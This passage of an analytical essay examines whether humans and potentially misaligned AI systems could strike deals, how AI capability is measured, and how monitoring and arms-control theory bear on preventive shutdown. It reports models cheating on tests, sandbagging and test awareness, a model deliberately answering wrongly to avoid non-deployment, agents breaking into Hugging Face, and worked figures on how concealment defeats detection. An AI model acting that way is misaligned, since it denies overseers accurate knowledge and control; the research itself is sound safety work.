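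Salib and Goldstein think an AI system might still gain from trading with humans, even if it could do every job better than they could. Its time could be so valuable that it would benefit from leaving some jobs to humans, an effect economists call comparative advantage. But they accept that high-power systems may need nothing from humans, and they do not present the rights they propose for AI systems as a complete solution. The proposal is most promising if AI capabilities grow slowly enough for trade to develop while both sides still need each other.

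Other proposals concern deals with a particular system before it becomes dangerous. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI company in 2028 that has automated its software engineering and cannot tell whether its current model is a schemer, a system that secretly works against its developers. The company might pay the model to reveal whether it is scheming and to help control later models. In *Linkpost*, a summary of the proposal, co-author Buck (2025) expects systems strong enough to take over to refuse such offers. Weaker ones may accept because they have no better option.

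*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* examines why these deals might fail. Developers can train false beliefs into a system or fake the messages it receives, so it may suspect that an offer is a test. Even if it receives money, it has no legal way to stop someone from taking the money back. New management might also refuse to pay what earlier management promised. Humans can check some evidence of misalignment immediately, but they can usually confirm only in hindsight that an AI has shown restraint.

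Each doubt the system has about a deal increases the share humans must offer. In the five-year case in the table, a lasting share of 14 percent was worth as much to the system as waiting. If the system thinks there is only an even chance that humans will deliver the share they promise, they have to offer about 29 percent, which is almost as much as they can give up before shutting it down becomes better for them. Modest distrust can therefore use up most of the gain from a deal even when both sides want one.

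Rapid capability growth could also make the period in which these deals are both necessary and affordable very short. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a fast takeoff in which a company controls one model so well that it has no need to pay it, and then finds after a single jump in capability that the model or its successor is too strong to buy off, even with $100 billion. A company that wanted to make a deal in that period would have to decide beforehand what it could offer and who could approve the offer.

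### Whether a promise survives a jump

Suppose that in the one-year example the system promises to take only 6 of the 20 years of pie once it becomes stronger. After the jump it can expect 10 from a conflict, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it would bring losses worth more than 4 years of pie, or if it does not want the extra share.

A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that an AI system might value additional resources less and less as it acquired more, so humans could satisfy it with a tiny fraction of all future resources. This would solve the problem only if the system's preferences stayed the same as it grew more capable. A jump in capability that came from retraining could also change what the system wanted, and then the party that made the promise would in effect no longer exist.

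A system might also bind itself in ways that people and states cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers AI systems that commit to a decision procedure and let others verify the commitment, perhaps with tools that examine a model's internal workings. They could also hand future decisions to a successor trained to follow particular rules. In principle, such a commitment could survive a power shift. But the essay is about bargaining between AI systems, and for simplicity it assumes that every commitment is fully credible. To rely on such a commitment, humans would need to check it themselves and confirm that the stronger system could not remove it.

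Human promises to the system have the reverse problem, since humans can most easily break them while the system is weak. A jump in capability would give the system the means to enforce those promises, but only if it still existed or its successor cared about them. An early system that expects to be replaced therefore has reason to prefer that humans fulfill their promises now.

This is why *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours exchanges that both sides can complete quickly and cannot reverse. A completed exchange can survive any jump in capability because neither side has a promise left to break. But it does not remove the coming power shift, so it reduces the incentive for prevention only if what humans bought helps them limit or control the next system. If they bought evidence that the present system was hostile, it might give them more reason to shut down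 others like it.

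## How gradual and how measurable AI progress has been

Whether humans have time to complete such exchanges depends on how fast AI systems are growing stronger and whether anyone can tell. Bargaining models assume a power shift of known size and speed, but researchers can measure only capability, and by December 2026 their measurements disagreed about how smoothly capability had grown. The evidence mainly concerns humans facing AI systems. A state watching a rival's AI programme also has difficulty judging how fast power is shifting, and it usually has less access.

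### A steady index and sudden single scores

Growth looks steady on broad measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, set a record of 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in November with 174. That five-point rise took about two months, compared with about four at the usual pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but caution that it is only one data point.

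Results on individual tests have changed much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 gives AI systems unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. The best score on comparable terms rose from 0.50 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that leading models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty.

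An index smooths out such changes because models master its component tests at different times. Its results therefore depend on which tests it includes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index. The model looked like a large jump on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines this jump. One possible explanation is that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

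Recent acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, each focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have deliberately sought improvement. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work.

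### Why steady growth can look like a jump

Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack in which each step is equally likely to succeed and any failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of success on each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

In a 32-step attack where every step is equally likely to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 98 percent raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 52 percent. An examiner who recorded only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time, and then what looked like a new ability. Real attacks are less uniform, because some steps are harder than others and a system can often retry, but any test that requires many steps to succeed in sequence will behave somewhat like this.

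Researchers debated this effect in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 study Goldstein cites as evidence of sudden jumps, argued that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, then improved quickly.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that apparent sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. The usual score gave a model no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, both of which can hide partial progress.

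The jumps can still be harmful. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and an attacker that fails at step 31 has not taken over the network, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one for people deciding whether to restrict a system. Schaeffer and colleagues' result suggests that evaluators can sometimes anticipate a jump by tracking partial progress, so it bears more on whether jumps are visible in advance than on whether they are sudden. Evaluators still have to know beforehand which partial score to track and how high it can go before the whole task becomes feasible.

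Some measures avoid thresholds. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It falls with every small improvement in prediction, but the fall does not show which new tasks a model can do.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all of these measures in *General capability*. He argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. If he is right, a straight line on Epoch's index shows steady growth in whatever the index measures, but capability itself might be growing in bursts.

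### Time horizons and their limits

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, measures a model's capability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and record their times. They then run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its success rate to task length, and find where the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can work unsupervised.

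The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Featured Research* describes generally similar rates of improvement on nine other benchmarks, in fields including science, robotics and self-driving. But METR expects the horizons themselves to differ enormously between kinds of work. Tests can also overstate how useful AI is in practice. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

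As with Ord's chess ratings, the scale affects how gradual the growth looks. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but on a linear chart it barely rises for years and then rises steeply.

The choice of tasks also changes the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth over a year from roughly tenfold to roughly seventeenfold.

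Uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive, since timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) finds it unclear whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

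Cheating by models makes progress even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. Its estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

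| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This was reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the developer, and an evaluator who relies on the trend is less able to notice a break from it.

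Five months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasting has not made up for this difficulty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a Planned Obsolescence writer who had since joined METR reported that their mid-January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative about a month later.

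### What developers see before anyone else

Most published scores are for publicly available models, but developers also have stronger models they have not released. METR staff needed special access to study the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If capabilities double every 89 days, a company that keeps a model internal for three months is about one doubling ahead of what outsiders can test.

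The best evidence about this gap comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

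Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

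Much of the evidence that progress has accelerated comes from three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that these models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone. Fable 5.2's score in November may have been the first public sign of the same acceleration, but a single score cannot establish that.

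Companies' public statements do not always show how much AI is speeding up their research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

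Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The true rate could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so even people with internal data cannot say with confidence whether it is above 2.

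Self-reported productivity is weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also summarises a separate survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and doubts even that estimate. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may also speed up research by much less if experiments still take as long to run.

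METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check how it reached that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster.

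### Test awareness and sandbagging

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a capability test, would make it look less capable. A model can sandbag selectively only if it can recognise when someone is testing it, an ability called test awareness.

In 2025 the evidence was fairly reassuring. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a review of GPT-5's written reasoning that helped determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

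By 2026 researchers were finding more signs that models could recognise when they were being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A study from November, which METR summarises, compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Redwood Research argues that current models can probably recognise when they are being tested, and could plausibly underperform on purpose in some important tests without anyone noticing.

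These findings show that sandbagging has become harder to rule out, but they do not show that it is common, and a model that recognises a test may still try its best. A low score may now reflect either a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance. Good behaviour has also become harder to interpret. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

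### From capability to power

Even a perfect capability test would not measure an AI system's chance of winning a conflict. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks in its original study involve interacting with other autonomous agents. In a conflict, the opponent responds, and the system may not get another attempt after a failed move.

The defenders' response can matter as much as the model's capability. The model in the earlier table that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes the attack 3 percent of the time. Its chance of success stays at 3 percent if its first failure alerts the defenders, but rises to 83 percent if it can make 50 independent attempts unnoticed. For a model that succeeds at 80 percent of steps, the two figures are 0.1 and 4 percent. Improving from 80 to 90 percent per step therefore adds about 3 percentage points to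 the chance of success if the first failure alerts the defenders, and about 79 points if all 50 attempts go unnoticed.

Real defences differ in similar ways. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws whose published fixes had not yet reached users. The researchers could not replicate the result with Chrome. The power this ability confers depends partly on how fast browser makers deliver fixes, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

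A single discovery could also shift power while barely moving an index. In early December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, following recent advances in cryptography. The details were still unclear, but thezvi, in *AI #197*, took the episode as a warning that AI will gain abilities people had not considered. If an AI system found a practical way to break widely used encryption, whoever controlled the method would immediately gain power, perhaps with no change in the system's benchmark scores. Conversely, a model can go from losing a video game to winning it almost every time without gaining any noticeable power over people.

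Nobody knows how to convert 15 points on Epoch's index into a change in the odds of a conflict. In the worked example, a year of growth that raised an AI system's power from 0.10 to 0.11 would give humans no reason to act preventively, while a rise to 0.7 would rule out any deal. The index could rise at its usual pace in either case.

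## What capability monitoring does to preventive incentives

Operators who cannot tell whether a system's power will be 0.11 or 0.7 in a year have to act on an estimate of how likely each is. Capability monitoring changes that estimate, which can make them more or less willing to leave the system running. It also changes how the system and its developer behave, because both may know they are being monitored. The worked figures here concern humans facing an AI system, but the main theory of monitoring comes from arms control between states.

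### When a test changes the decision

Suppose humans think that a system will make a dangerous jump with probability *q*, where a dangerous jump means a rise in power large enough to rule out a deal. Restriction costs *C*, mainly the system's lost work, whether or not a jump was coming. If humans wait and the jump comes, they lose *L*. They do better to restrict the system if *qL* > *C*, or

*q* > *C*/*L*.

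The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any published source. Restriction sacrifices 2 years of pie and always prevents the jump, which would make humans lose 10 years of pie, so restriction is worthwhile when the probability of a jump is above 0.2. A test detects 80 percent of coming jumps and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of systems that will not jump.

If humans suspect that 30 percent of systems will jump and have no test, they restrict every system and are wrong in 70 percent of cases. Suppose they test 1,000 systems. The test flags 240 of the 300 that will jump and 35 of the 700 that will not. Of the 725 systems with clean results, 60 will jump, or about 8 percent, which is too few to justify restricting them. Humans therefore restrict only the 275 flagged systems.

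If humans start out thinking a system has a 10 percent chance of jumping, then without the test they restrict nothing. With the test, they restrict the 125 systems out of 1,000 that it flags, because 64 percent of those will jump. The test therefore reduces restriction when humans were already suspicious and increases it when they were not.

| Initial suspicion | Test | Systems restricted | Wrongly restricted | Jumps missed | Average loss, in years of pie |
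|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 100% | 70% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | Detects 80% of jumps | 27.5% | 3.5% | 6% | 1.15 |
| 30% | Detects 16% of jumps | 100% | 70% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | None | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10% | Detects 80% of jumps | 12.5% | 4.5% | 2% | 0.45 |
| 10% | Detects 16% of jumps | 6.1% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 0.96 |

Humans gain from the good test in both cases, so more restriction does not mean that monitoring has failed. But the test affects their decision only if their initial suspicion is between about 1.5 and 54 percent. Above that range, even a clean result leaves them too worried to wait.

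The rows with 16 percent detection show what happens if systems hide four out of five of the jumps that the test would have caught. At an initial suspicion of 30 percent, a clean result now lowers suspicion only to about 27 percent, so humans again restrict every system, including those that hid nothing. They do so even if they have never caught a system concealing its abilities, as long as they believe detection has fallen below about 45 percent. Such concealment is plausible. In one experiment by the research organisation Apollo Research, a model at first gave wrong answers after reading that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*.

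### What follows a high score

Monitoring can deter a party that is still deciding whether to grow in secret, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. An AI system that has already become more capable can only decide whether to reveal this, and that decision depends on what humans will do with what they learn.

Suppose that running freely is worth 10 to the system and being shut down is worth nothing. If it performs honestly, the test flags it 80 percent of the time. If it conceals its abilities, the test flags it 16 percent of the time, and humans then shut it down. If humans also shut it down for a high score, honesty is worth 2 to the system and concealment is worth 8.4. Honesty becomes the better choice only if a flagged system that performed honestly keeps at least 8 of the 10. If a separate audit caught half of the concealment that the test misses, keeping 2.75 would be enough. Humans can therefore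 get honest results by treating high scores more mildly, catching more concealment, or both.

Mild treatment also has problems. The system must not keep the means to make the jump, so humans might, for example, stop its further training but let it continue its present work. They would also have to keep their promise after a high score, when they have the most reason to break it. In the example that starts with 30 percent suspicion, an alarm raises it to 87 percent.

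A developer's interest in testing depends on what humans would do without a test. At 30 percent suspicion, they would restrict the system, so a test gives the developer a 72.5 percent chance of avoiding restriction. At 10 percent suspicion, they would leave the system alone, so a test adds a 12.5 percent risk of restriction. Developers whose systems already worry people therefore have a reason to invite testing, while developers of apparently safe systems have a reason to avoid it or to test half-heartedly. Restricting untested systems by default would give both a reason to cooperate.

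### What better information leaves unsolved

Monitoring addresses private information but does not by itself solve the commitment problem. In the one-year example, no deal could hold even with full information, so a perfect test would not have helped.

Monitoring can also show humans that they have little time left to act. In the earlier example of a jump at an unknown time in the next 20 years, the chance of a jump in the first year was 5 percent, below the roughly 8 percent that would justify acting. If monitoring showed that the jump would come within two years, that chance would rise to 50 percent, and humans would do better to act at once. If it showed that the jump was at least ten years away, they could safely wait and keep benefiting from the system's work in the meantime. Better monitoring helps humans time preventive action more accurately, which may lead them to take more of it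 or less.

Monitoring can help with the commitment problem if the parties have agreed on a limit, because it can make cheating unprofitable.

### How much detection a limit needs

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this kind of agreement between two states. One state can build weapons in secret, and the other can respond by going to war or building its own. Building weapons costs *k* and succeeds in each period with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability *s*. Under a deal, the state that could arm refrains in return for better terms, which it loses if the other state catches it cheating.

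Let *R* be how much better off that state is under the deal than after punishment, and *W* how much better off it would be if it had successfully armed. In a slightly simplified notation, it keeps the deal if

δ[λ + *s*(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ δλ*W* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, either because the other party catches it or because its new weapons become known.

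The one-year example supplies most of the figures for humans and an AI system. Conflict now is worth −2 years of pie to the system, and conflict after the jump is worth 10, so *W* is 12. Humans can leave the system at most 30 percent of the pie, or 6 years' worth, before shutting it down becomes better for them, so *R* is at most 8. If secret growth costs nothing, the lowest detection rate at which the limit holds is as follows.

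| Chance that secret growth succeeds before the next check | Humans leave the system 30% of the pie | Humans leave the system 15% of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 30% | 21% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | No rate is enough |
| 70% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

More generous terms can substitute for better detection. When the chance of success is 30 percent, halving the system's share nearly triples the detection rate that humans need. Frequent checks also help, because they reduce what a system can achieve between checks. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring has no side effects, some imperfect level of monitoring can always support a deal, however decisive the new weapons would be. But they assume periods too short for much growth. A system that could make the entire jump between two checks would violate that assumption, which is why no detection rate is enough in the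 bottom row.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between verification and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to show that one side is complying, but not so much that the other side gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides cannot reach a deal. This adds a second commitment problem, because the monitoring side cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

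An AI system could face the same problem. To verify that it was not growing, inspectors might need to know where all its copies run and how it reasons, which would also help them shut it down. Suppose this knowledge reduced what humans would lose in a conflict from 4 years of pie to 1. Acting at once would then be worth 17 years of pie to them instead of 14, so they would now leave the system at most 15 percent of the pie. If secret growth had a 30 percent chance of success before the next check, the required detection rate would rise from 21 to 60 percent. The inspections would therefore make the deal harder to sustain unless they also greatly improved detection.

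Coe and Vaynman's historical cases concern states. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it feared the United States would use them to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence either, and learned of some hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. Both countries would have been better off with verified disarmament than with the war of 2003. But Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

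Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure of Germany's inferiority. The naval limits of that period succeeded partly because governments could count large warships through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off was not rare. But much of their evidence is what officials said in private and in negotiations, and a government can cite the need for secrecy when it refuses inspections for other reasons. Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that changes of leadership and social unrest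 can also make agreements possible.

### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. They apply the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology occupies its own facilities. Military and civilian AI look almost identical and run throughout the economy and the armed forces, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. To verify a limit on AI, inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and how a state uses its models, all of which a rival could exploit.

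They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to carry recognisable marks, such as digital watermarks or special hardware. This could make military uses easier to see, but it would not limit the growth in general capability that creates the preventive motive in the worked example. A cap on total computing power might avoid part of the difficulty because it would apply to both civilian and military training, though inspectors would still need a way to tell what a data centre was doing.

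The chapter also assumes that other companies and governments will learn of major breakthroughs fairly quickly. The signs of acceleration in Anthropic's unreleased models weaken that assumption. Other contributors to the volume disagree about the value of openness between states. Sarah Kreps expects a more transparent race to be more stable, while Karl Mueller warns that transparency can also make a rival better able to attack.

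### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began testing these ideas in practice in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The evaluators are there to observe both the AI system, which might conceal its abilities or aims, and the company, which might not disclose everything it knows.

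In the past, evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Apollo Research says the problem arose far too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch it. In the model of limits, testing only at release makes the gap between checks as long as a whole development cycle.

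Anthropic was the first to implement its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague, apart from a few excluded categories. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

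OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the accompanying terms offer them "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has a separate task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for attempts by models to undermine human control of themselves or their successors, and METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

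| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six employees | Six employees, for four months |
| What they see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records |
| When | During development and internal use | During training, evaluation and internal use |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Restricted contact with staff |
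| What they can publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent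 organisation has sued OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept its September promise. He also quotes a term that lets Apollo Research publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so, which is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know that a gap exists.

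### Do the arrangements fit the theory?

The trade-off between transparency and security explains much of this. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps even its own researchers who work on other Anthropic projects away from the embedded team's work. The risk of leaks is real. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

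The theory is less able to explain why OpenAI limits which employees outsiders can talk to. A company willing to show outsiders its source code has already exposed some of its most valuable technical secrets, so it probably has other reasons for restricting conversations. It may fear embarrassment or legal claims, or want to keep unrelated business matters private. The bargaining model leaves out these motives, but limits imposed because of them have the same effect on detection, because employees often know which questions an evaluator should ask.

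Evaluators who get access must also reach judgments that others can trust. Anthropic says that they need the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. People can review only a small part of what thousands of AI agents produce. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and, as Mother Jones reports, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people. Both companies also choose who examines them, so the examiners' independence is a concern.

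There is little evidence yet on how much difference embedding makes. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed several such reports before it received the new access, and its list of publications does not show whether the embedded team wrote the October and November reviews. OpenAI's arrangement is only a few weeks old.

METR's wider work at Anthropic has nevertheless both weakened and strengthened preventive incentives. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, which is a reason to leave those models running. It also found that research had accelerated, which increased concern about future models, and Boise State Public Radio reports that some people in the field are now calling for regulation. We would expect this from the decision rule when monitoring is reassuring about the present system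 but worrying about the next one.

Most of the reported terms cover access and publication, not what either company must do if evaluators find something dangerous. A critical report could lead customers, investors or legislators to press for restrictions, but a fast jump in capability might not leave enough time for that. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory outside tests and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Tests would be more useful for stopping a jump if a bad result had a definite consequence. But developers and AI systems would also gain more from a misleadingly low score, so the agency's evaluators would need better access than a company might offer voluntarily when it faces only a critical report.

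## Preventive incentives between states that compete in AI

An agency with the power to block dangerous models could stop developers in its own country but would have no authority over those in a rival state. A government that fears a foreign AI programme has to negotiate, sabotage the programme or go to war. In this case both parties are states, usually the United States and China, and AI matters as a source of power for one of them.

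### Wars to prevent a monopoly and wars to keep one

A state might start a war to stop a rival from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or it might develop AGI first and then attack to stop others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Across three scenarios in which preventive pressure could lead to war, they judge the probability low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In a war to keep a monopoly, the leading state is the declining party, because its relative power will fall as its rival catches up.

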